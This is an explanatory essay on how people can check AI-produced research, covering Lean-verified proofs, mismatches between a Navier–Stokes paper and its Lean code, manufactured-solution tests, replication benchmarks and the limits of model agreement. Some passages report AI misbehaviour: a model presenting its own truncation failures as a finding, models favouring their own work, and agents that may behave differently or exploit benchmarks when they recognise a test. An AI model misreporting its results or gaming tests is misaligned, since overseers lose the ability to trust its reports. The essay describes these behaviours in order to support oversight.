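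Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Xena notes that Lean has had such a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore had several other checkers examine the exported proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. In Sutherland's run, one of these two accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

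Not every run had finished when the certificate appeared. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel was still checking the full export, although it had already accepted every file individually. This soon mattered less, because on 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six available kernels accepted it the next day, after a five-hour run.

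Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he released the proof one day after the company's stock-market debut. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, so this hardly matters here, though it would be a reason for caution with most claims. The proof also has no accompanying paper, so argument fidelity does not apply.

### Navier–Stokes, a paper and a proof that differ

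The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth solution to these equations, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can "blow up", meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. The company published a paper and Lean code that, according to its repository, formalises the paper's results.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean code does not follow the original paper's proof, so checking the code does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

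One difference is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns a function F that repeats in two directions. The lemma reverses a certain kind of differentiation, written N, and limits how large the result N⁻¹F can be. If ‖G‖ᵣ stands for the largest size that a function G and its derivatives up to order r can reach, the two versions are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it requires seven derivatives of F, rather than six, to control two derivatives of the result.

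The extra derivative comes from a cruder way of adding up waves. Both arguments break F into waves of different frequencies k. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave of frequency k has strength at most about 1/kʳ. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by kᵐ, and reversing N multiplies it by at most about k. With r = m + 4, each wave contributes about 1/k³, and with r = m + 5, about 1/k⁴. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k, so the totals are sums of terms like 1/k² and 1/k³, both of which are finite. This gives no reason to think the paper's estimate is false, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

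A second, larger difference is in the proof that two solutions must coincide. Both the paper and the Lean code bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound uses one measure of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound uses an additional measure, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper also cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation instead.

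On Eigner and colleagues' scale, the main theorem would count as "proof changed" and Lemma 8.6 as "statement changed". The changed proof matters little to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen. But the change to Lemma 8.6 matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work and might assume it passed the check because the paper is Lean-verified.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to how AI systems translate proofs. The system writes a Lean proof, using the paper as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the Lean proof follows the paper's reasoning. They also gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT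 found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the translation had compiled would wrongly conclude that the original proof was sound.

This resembles the package that Winsberg describes in simulation, where modellers adjust a program until its results are acceptable. Lean's check is strong enough to guarantee the theorem, so adjusting the proof can only make it stop matching the paper. If the AI system may also revise the statement, the theorem can stop matching the original question too.

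### What the undecidability result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system, however capable, could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their result concerns ambiguities. They compare resolving them with the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program.

An ambiguity can depend on a hard computation even when the wording looks clear. Suppose a text begins "let n be the smallest whole number that appears in a solution of this equation". If the equation has no solution, the phrase refers to nothing. But in Lean, the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention, so a direct translation would compile and treat n as 0. Translating the sentence faithfully requires knowing whether the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can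 decide this for every equation in whole numbers.

The result places the general task of resolving ambiguities above the halting problem in a ranking called the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many successive limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, answering "it never stops" until the program stops. The answer is eventually right, but while the program is still running, nobody can tell in general whether the answer will change. No fixed number of limits is enough to resolve ambiguities in general.

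This theorem is about all possible texts, and it doesn't show how hard any particular one is. Programmers prove every day that particular programs stop. In the same way, number theorists could read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and agree that it is the right one. The theorem also doesn't predict how often AI translations go wrong in practice, which has to be measured by experiment. Some evidence is discouraging. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AI systems to check the meaning. The translations turned out to contain many incorrect statements.

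Eigner and colleagues conclude from the theorem that people must stay involved, but this does not follow for every kind of ambiguity. An author can settle whether 0.37 is exact or rounded by saying what they meant, but their intentions do not help determine whether an equation has a solution, and a person may be no better able than a machine to find out. The better reason to keep people involved is that whoever makes a claim has to decide what they are claiming.

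The theorem also does not affect the kernel's result. A formal statement with a valid formal proof follows from the axioms, however difficult it is to translate a paper into formal statements.

### Formal proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend machine-checked proofs to the natural sciences. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, built a system in which an AI agent proposes assumptions, derives an answer from them and proves the derivation in Lean. A human scientist then reads only the assumptions and the conclusion. They tried two agents on four small problems, including how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 to 60 degrees. Both agents produced correct answers with accepted proofs for all four. The reviewer never had to read more than 97 lines of a proof, although the longest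 had 428. For one of the coffee proofs, the reviewer read 16 of 273 lines.

Machine-checked proofs save considerable work, but only in verification. If an agent assumes that coffee cools at a rate proportional to its temperature difference from the room, Lean can check everything that follows from this, but it cannot check whether the law fits an uncovered cup that loses heat by evaporation. Medvedev and colleagues leave that judgement to the scientist. Oreskes and her coauthors described the same problem for groundwater. The derivation is closed, but its assumptions connect it to an open system, and stating them in a formal language does not make them better supported.

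The formal language does provide a complete list of the assumptions used in the derivation. An ordinary argument leaves some of them unstated. For example, a short calculation about drawing balls from a box may omit the assumption that nobody puts the balls back. Lean will not accept the proof until every assumption it uses is explicit, so a reviewer at least knows which assumptions to judge. However, the four problems were simple, and experts know the relevant physics and statistics well. If the system were unfamiliar, a reviewer might have little idea how to assess even a short list of assumptions.

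### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem without understanding its proof. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves its extension to a family called Dirichlet L-functions, so results that needed only the hypothesis or this extension now hold without that condition. Volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain a machine-checked proof of Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers.

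A proof that people can read may offer less certainty than a machine-checked one. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

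Like the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Lean code does not explain why its theorem is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks it will take years to distil the ideas.

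Some of the difficulty came from the form of the first version. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report on the shortened proof, explains that the final argument used only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. Volunteers who deleted unused code could remove only about 8 percent, and their version never compiled. Sernau, his colleagues and Claude rewrote the proof, removing more than 99 percent of the code, and also produced a documented edition of about 300,000 lines for human readers. So a proof that nobody can read when it appears may become more readable within days if someone rewrites it.

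Researchers can also use formal code to answer some questions about why a proof works. According to the notes from MIT, when someone changes a constant in a formal proof, the compiler identifies exactly which later steps need to be checked again. Alpöge's code covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect a similar result. Someone who wants to extend it could replace a definition with a more general one and see which lemmas fail. That would locate the obstacles, but a person or another AI system would still have to work out how to get around them.

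## Tests on problems with known answers

Most research results do not come with a formal proof. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a simulation, data analysis or experiment can instead test its method on problems whose correct answers they have from another source. A good test of this kind can reveal a small coding mistake to someone who has never read the code.

### Exact solutions

The simplest test uses an equation with a known exact solution, like the one for the cooling coffee. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) mention roughly 270 documented test cases for the commercial engineering codes ANSYS and ABAQUS, but complain that nearly all of them aim to show that the codes are accurate enough for engineering and do not measure the numerical error precisely. Exact solutions are also scarce. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting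 Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) reports that, for air flowing past a vehicle at hypersonic speed, they cover only a small part of what engineers want to simulate.

Exact solutions often exist because something in the problem is unusually simple, and that simplicity can keep a test from revealing a mistake. Roy (2005), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, gives the example of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed rises at a constant rate from the stationary plate to the moving one. The term for internal friction depends on how that rate changes, so in this problem it is zero everywhere. A programmer could accidentally double that term, and the code would still give the right answer.

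### Choosing the answer first

In the method of manufactured solutions, engineers choose a solution first, then construct a problem for it and give the code only the problem.

Suppose a rod of length 1 is heated along its length while its ends stay at temperature zero. In suitable units, the temperature u satisfies −u″ = f, where f is the heating at each point. If the tester chooses u = sin(πx), differentiating twice gives −u″ = π² sin(πx), so the tester supplies the code with f = π² sin(πx) and has it solve for u. For more complicated equations, substituting the chosen function into the original equation usually leaves a remainder. The tester adds that remainder to the equation as a "source term", which makes the chosen function an exact solution.

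The code divides the rod into steps of length h and replaces −u″ with a central difference, which uses only the values at neighbouring points:

(2u(x) − u(x−h) − u(x+h)) / h²

With h = 0.1, this gives nine equations for the nine points inside the rod. The true temperature at the midpoint is 1, and the code gives 1.00827. Halving h to 0.05 reduces the error from 0.00827 to 0.00206.

Theory predicts how quickly this error should shrink. The central difference departs from −u″ by an amount proportional to h², so halving h should divide the error by about 4. In general, if the error is proportional to hᵖ, then p is the order of accuracy, and the tester can calculate it from two runs:

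p = log₂(0.00827 / 0.00206) ≈ 2.0

The observed order matches the theoretical one. If a programmer puts the right-hand end of the rod one step too far out, at 1 + h, the midpoint errors become 0.150 and 0.0767, and the observed order falls to about 1.

Other tests could easily miss this bug. The error still shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter, and with h = 0.001 it is only 0.0016, smaller than the correct code's error at h = 0.05. Roy ranks four ways of judging a code, from weakest to strongest: an expert thinks the output looks right, the error is small, the error shrinks with finer steps, and the error shrinks at the predicted rate. On a fine grid, the code with the misplaced end would probably pass the first three.

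### How the order test can mislead

The result can depend on where along the rod the tester measures the error. Suppose a different bug makes the code read the heating one step too far to the right. The heating is symmetric about the middle of the rod, so a small shift to the right has the same effect at the midpoint as a shift to the left, and the error there has no term proportional to h.

| Code | Point | Error at h = 0.1 | Error at h = 0.05 | Observed order |
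|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | x = 0.5 | 0.00827 | 0.00206 | 2.0 |
| End of rod one step too far out | x = 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.0767 | 1.0 |
| Heating read one step to the right | x = 0.5 | 0.0411 | 0.0103 | 2.0 |
| Heating read one step to the right | x = 0.2 | 0.0410 | 0.0267 | 0.6 |

A tester who checked only the midpoint would pass the code with the shifted heating. The order at x = 0.2 reveals the bug, as would an average of the error over the whole rod, the kind of measure Roy uses in his main example. He describes a test of two codes for frictionless flow on five grids, from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129. One code approached an order of 2, as theory predicts. The other seemed to settle slightly above 2, and Roy thought finer grids would probably give a clearer answer.

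Correct code can produce an unexpected order of accuracy. *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020) reports an observed order of 4 for a method whose theoretical order is 2. The observed order was higher because some of the errors cancelled for that particular manufactured solution. *OpenSBLI* (2016) reports tests of automatically generated simulation code at six theoretical orders from 2 to 12. The highest order gave an anomalous result, probably because the errors had become as small as the computer's rounding errors. Roy recommends keeping rounding errors at least 100 times smaller than the error under test.

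Since the test examines only a program's output, it works equally well on AI-written code. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, notes that a user can measure the observed order without access to the source code. But manufactured solutions often require some access, because the tester must add the source term. Roy notes that the method also needs a new source term for each option that changes the equations, does not easily handle shock waves because it assumes smooth solutions, and usually cannot find mistakes that only make a code slow or prone to crashing. Like all verification, the method does not test whether the equations describe the world accurately, a point that *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) stresses for a code that simulates plasmas.

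The order test is powerful because a correct code must match a number that theory predicts, and because the code applies the same instructions to the artificial problem as to the real one. For a research agent, no theory predicts how much rarer its mistakes should become when it has twice as long to think, and it may take a completely different approach to the next problem. Its testers therefore need many problems, and the score is only a sample of how it performs.

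### Predicting results before they are public

The cleanest way to test a predictor against known answers is to use answers that nobody has published yet. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run such tests every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined or are about to determine. Teams receive only each protein's chemical sequence, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the protein a team put in roughly the right place. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment.

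A contest like this can only cover questions that somebody will soon answer. Researchers can get more test problems from studies finished after a model's training data ended. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from a 2023 journal and had experts write a second version of each with altered findings. Language models picked the real version 81 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for 171 neuroscientists. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so if test-takers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the models knew about 63 percent of the answers and the neuroscientists about 27 percent.

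The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. A late publication date alone would be weaker protection than CASP's secrecy, because authors often post drafts or give talks months before a paper appears, and an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Choosing between two written results is also much easier than designing a study and interpreting its data.

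### Reproducing published papers

Replication benchmarks test more of the research process by asking an agent to reproduce a published result. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent had to run a paper's original code and answer questions about the output. At the hardest level, it also had to install the required software and work out which commands to run. Some programs give slightly different numbers each time, so the researchers ran the code three times to decide which answers to accept. The best agent in 2024 got 21 percent of the hardest tasks right. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent, which rose to 95 percent after the benchmark's developers corrected grading errors by hand.

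*PaperBench*, by Starace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the job into 8,316 items that a grader could mark separately. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21 percent of the marks. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for the best model. Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the design is still useful because the separate marks show which parts of the work failed.

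PaperBench uses an AI judge to avoid marking thousands of items by hand. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, finds that such judges can be reliable on complex tasks if they answer simple questions that people have written in advance. Judging a whole piece of research without such questions is harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from its flawed ones.

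An agent replicating a paper, unlike one doing new research, can see what result to expect. If its first attempt gives 71 percent accuracy and the paper reports 84, the agent can tell that something is wrong and keep looking for the mistake. On an open question, it would have no such warning and might report 71.

An overseer may also want to repeat an agent's own work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the code was public for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 percent.

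### Planting errors

Testers can also insert errors into a paper and count how many a human or AI reviewer reports. This method is the most similar to a manufactured solution, because the testers choose the answer before building the problem.

Human reviewers do badly on such tests. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a study in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ were sent papers with nine major planted errors each. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Ordinary peer review is therefore a weak standard for judging an AI reviewer.

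Errors that researchers made in published work provide a harder test. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) used 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the 91 errors, and only about 6 percent of the errors it reported were among those 91. Some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed, so the second figure could be too low. Tests with planted errors have the same problem, unless the testers start from a paper they are sure is otherwise correct.

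Testers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a technique software engineers call error seeding. Suppose they plant 20 errors in a batch of papers, and an AI reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. If it finds genuine errors at the same 75 percent rate, the batch had 40 genuine errors and 10 remain. But if it finds them at only half that rate, the batch had 80 and 50 remain. Testers can easily imitate a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, but they will struggle to plant a misconception they share, as most nineteenth-century physicists shared the belief in the aether.

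### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Much research has no single correct answer to compare with. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, instead gave AI models tasks like those its own staff do and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, without human help.

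The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this score still means failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement.

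GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. Including a problem with a known answer in the experiment would probably have exposed the mistake, since a model that returns no answer to 2 + 2 is more likely to have hit a limit than to be bad at addition.

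Epoch published a second trial in November, again with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did match a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

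The two leaders are 17 points apart even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An overseer who had only the index would have expected them to do about equally well. However, the trial was small, took place at one organisation, and relied on graders' judgement of what counts as good work. Epoch also changes the tasks as models improve. In October, it dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so the average covers only work that is still difficult for models.

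### From known cases to unknown ones

All these tests are useful to an overseer only if success on them is a reason to trust the agent on a question that nobody has answered. That inference needs five premises:

1. The agent gave the accepted answer to a large share of the test problems.
2. The accepted answers are correct, and the graders applied them properly.
3. The agent reached its answers by doing the research, without recalling them or looking them up.
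4. The agent works in the same way when nobody has the answer.
5. The new question resembles the test problems in whatever affects the agent's chance of being right.

If all five premises hold, the agent will probably be right about new questions roughly as often as it was on the test. The overseer can read the agent's share of accepted answers from the results, but any of the other four premises could be false.

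Answer keys contain mistakes, as the corrected CORE-Bench scores show. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Errors in the key can make an agent look worse than it is, but they can also hide an agent's mistake when the key contains the same one.

Memory can make an agent look more capable than it is. If it recalls the answers to 30 of 100 test problems from its training data and solves half of the other 70, it scores 65 percent, although it would solve only 50 percent of new problems. Testers can check for this with fresh problems of the same kind. For example, Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs in the original and 35 percent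 in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also win more often there, so the comparison does not measure how much the model's prior knowledge helped. But the result makes it unlikely that the original score came from memory alone.

A test can also give an agent help that it won't have on open questions. Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of being right on each attempt, and its developers count a problem as solved if any of five independent attempts matches the known answer. The agent will score about 92 percent. On an open question, it can still produce five answers, but nobody has an answer key to pick out the right one. Repeated tuning has a similar effect. Oberkampf and Trucano observe that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, analysts often adjust its settings until the two match, which rarely fixes the underlying weakness. The experiment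 then no longer provides independent evidence that the model is right.

Solved problems are also likely to be easier than open ones. Imagine a field with 100 easy questions, which an agent answers correctly 95 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. People have so far answered 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones. The agent would be right on 88 percent of the answered questions but only 67 percent of the unanswered ones. Testers could correct for this if they knew which open questions were hard, but often they find out only when someone solves them. Engineers testing a simulation code can use numerical theory to judge roughly whether a new problem is like the tested ones, for example because its solution is smooth. No comparable theory exists for research agents. How far people may rely on an agent beyond the tested range depends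 on what they will use the result for.

Finally, an agent may recognise that it is taking a test, because a tidy, self-contained problem with a definite answer looks different from ordinary research. An agent that works more carefully on such problems will get a score that overstates its everyday reliability, and one that exploits the benchmark may score highly without doing the research at all. Testers can try to hide known-answer problems among real work, as airports do when they test security staff with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. For a research agent, the hidden problem would need to look unsolved even though the tester already has the answer. Unpublished results can serve this purpose, but testers need a steady supply because each result stops being useful once it is public.

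## What agreement between independent models shows

Known-answer tests can't check a result on a question that nobody has answered, but an overseer can give the question to several models and compare their results. Scientists have done this with simulations for decades. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models were less likely to make the same mistake.

### Intercomparison, replication and validation

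Intercomparison means comparing the results that separately built models or separate teams get on the same problem. Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs, often with the original method or even the original code. Someone who reruns a program and gets the same number has replicated the result, including the effect of any bug in the program. If they write a separate program instead, the bug may show up as a difference between the two results.

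Validation compares a model with the world. If ten programmers each solve the equation for the cooling coffee correctly, their programs will agree, but comparing the programs cannot reveal that the equation leaves out evaporation.

The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which climate scientists started in 1995. Its organisers define a set of experiments, and research centres around the world run them on their own models and publish the output in a common format. In one standard experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, so it doubles after about 70 years. In another, the models simulate the climate since 1850, which lets scientists compare them with weather records as well as with each other. All the models show warming when carbon dioxide rises, but the amount differs between them. In the project's sixth round, their estimates of long-run warming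 from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees Celsius.

### Two comparisons with opposite outcomes

Oil companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes, which software turns into a picture of the rock. The companies that write this software compete and keep their code secret, so they have independently programmed many of the same published algorithms. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine of these packages. All nine processed the same data through the same 14 published algorithms in the same order, using the same settings, which were all specified in a 46-page document.

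After the first step, which only read the data from tape, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent. Their results differed by around 8 percent at the fourth comparison point, and by around 100 percent at the stage where a geologist would interpret the picture. Hardware could not explain this drop from six significant figures of agreement to one, because a single package run on different machines had kept four. Hatton warns that differences this large could lead a company to drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. The original 1994 paper estimates that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, according to its abstract, which Wilson (2021) reproduces in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*.

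Physicists got a much better result when they compared programs for density-functional theory, which calculates the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the theory, so users choose an approximation for it. Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, used the same approximation throughout and ran 15 codes, in 40 variants, on crystals of 71 elements. They calculated how each crystal's energy changes as its volume shrinks or grows by up to 6 percent, then measured the gap between each pair of codes' energy curves.

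The codes that treat every electron explicitly differed by at most about one thousandth of an electronvolt per atom. This corresponds to an average difference of 0.38 percent in the predicted volume, about as large as the gap between high-quality experiments on copper, silver and gold. The agreement is strong evidence of precision, or verification in the terms used earlier. It does not validate the accuracy of the results, because all the codes solve the same equations and an error in the shared approximation affects them all.

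These codes had not always agreed so well. Published values for the size of silicon's basic crystal unit once differed by 0.05 ångströms, about as much as the theory differed from experiment, but recent versions of the codes agree to within 0.01 ångströms. Developers had improved their methods partly by comparing codes. Secrecy had made such comparisons difficult for the seismic companies. But openness also lets a developer adjust a new code until it matches the others, and the match is then no longer an independent check on them.

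### From agreement to truth

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins defended the use of several simplified models of the same system by saying that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call a result that survives such changes of model robust. The argument from robustness to truth has two premises:

1. Several models give the same result.
2. If the result were false, they would probably not all have given it, because they would have gone wrong in different ways.

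If models that are usually right agree on a result, it is probably true, but how probable depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose an overseer thinks a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and consults three models that each answer correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three support the hypothesis, its probability rises to 98.5 percent. If the three are copies of one model, it rises only to 80 percent, the same as for a single answer. If they behave like copies half the time and independently the other half, it rises to 86 percent, so even this partial dependence removes most of the benefit of the extra models.

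A formula from Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, separates the strength of each model's evidence from the similarity between the models:

joint ratio = (product of the individual ratios) × S(true) / S(false)

A model's individual ratio is the probability that it would support the hypothesis if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability if it were false. Here that is 0.8/0.2, or 4. S is the probability that all the models give these results, divided by what that probability would be if the models were independent. For three copies of one model, S is 0.8/0.8³, or about 1.56, if the hypothesis is true, and 0.2/0.2³, or 25, if it is false. The joint ratio is then 4³ × 1.56/25, which is 4, the same as for one model. The two extra copies add no evidence because copies are far more likely than independent models to be wrong together.

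Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) considers several ways to argue that a prediction is likely to be true because climate models agree on it, and finds that none of them works. One requires the models to cover the whole range of plausible possibilities, so that at least one must be right. But the available models are the ones that research centres happened to build, and nobody knows where the plausible range ends. Another treats the models as voters, or as a random sample, which would require them to be sufficiently independent of each other. Parker concludes that agreement among today's models does not by itself show that a prediction is likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. Her criticism does not affect the support that climate predictions get from physics and observations.

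Dethier replies that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. If the question is whether the warming from doubled carbon dioxide lies between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees or outside that range, each model only has to do better than a coin flip, and the models must not be too much more alike in their errors than in their successes. Only a remarkably bad model would fail the first condition. But agreement can't show which of two overlapping ranges is right. If five models estimate 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 degrees, all five estimates fall within a range of 1.5 to 4.5, but they also fall within a range of 2.0 to 5.0. Dethier thinks many of the interesting questions in climate science involve overlapping answers like these, and that scientists should answer them with statistical methods that use the models' actual estimates.

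Other defenders of robustness, such as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, use it to identify causes. Suppose many climate models share one mechanism but otherwise differ, and all of them reproduce past warming. If separate experiments also support the mechanism, it probably explains the warming. This argument relies on what the models share, so the overlap doesn't weaken it. But it also needs independent evidence for the mechanism, which is often missing when several research agents reach the same surprising conclusion.

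Parker and Dethier disagree less than it seems. The three copies above do confirm the hypothesis, since even one model's answer does. But an overseer with three answers wants to know how much the second and third add, which depends heavily on how independent the models are.

### Family trees of climate models

Climate modellers usually reuse code from an earlier version of their own model, and sometimes they borrow an entire atmosphere or ocean component from another centre. Norway's NorESM, for example, was developed from an American model, and one of Australia's ACCESS models uses the British Met Office's atmosphere model.

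Reto Knutti and colleagues showed that this ancestry is visible in the results. They measured how much each pair of models differed in their maps of temperature and rainfall, then grouped similar models into a family tree, as biologists do with differences in DNA. Models from the same centre ended up on neighbouring branches, and so did models from different centres that shared an atmosphere component. In 2013 Knutti and colleagues reported that most of the newest generation were also closely related to their predecessors. Counting models by name therefore counts some families several times.

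### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Programs can share errors even when they share no code, because programmers working separately can make the same mistake. Engineers of safety-critical systems discovered this through N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

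*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable, but more than one of them failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

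In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the shared failures to two causes that keeping the programmers apart could not prevent. Some programmers made equivalent logical errors because parts of the problem were harder than others. Different errors also caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were unusual in a way that exposed weaknesses in several parts of the solution.

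Voting is still useful. If joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts, the three-version system above would fail on about 30 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single version. But claiming the reliability that independence would give is dangerous. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. For example, to be 95 percent confident that a majority of the versions fails together less than once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure, which is no easier than testing the whole system directly.

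The Shape of Code notes that cheap AI-written programs have revived interest in the method, which used to be expensive because every extra version needed another team. But if the same language model writes every version, the versions don't even come from separate programmers.

### The effective number of independent estimates

A short formula shows how much shared error costs. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of the error in their average is

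σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m estimates were fully independent, the variance of the error in their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n models are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
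| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

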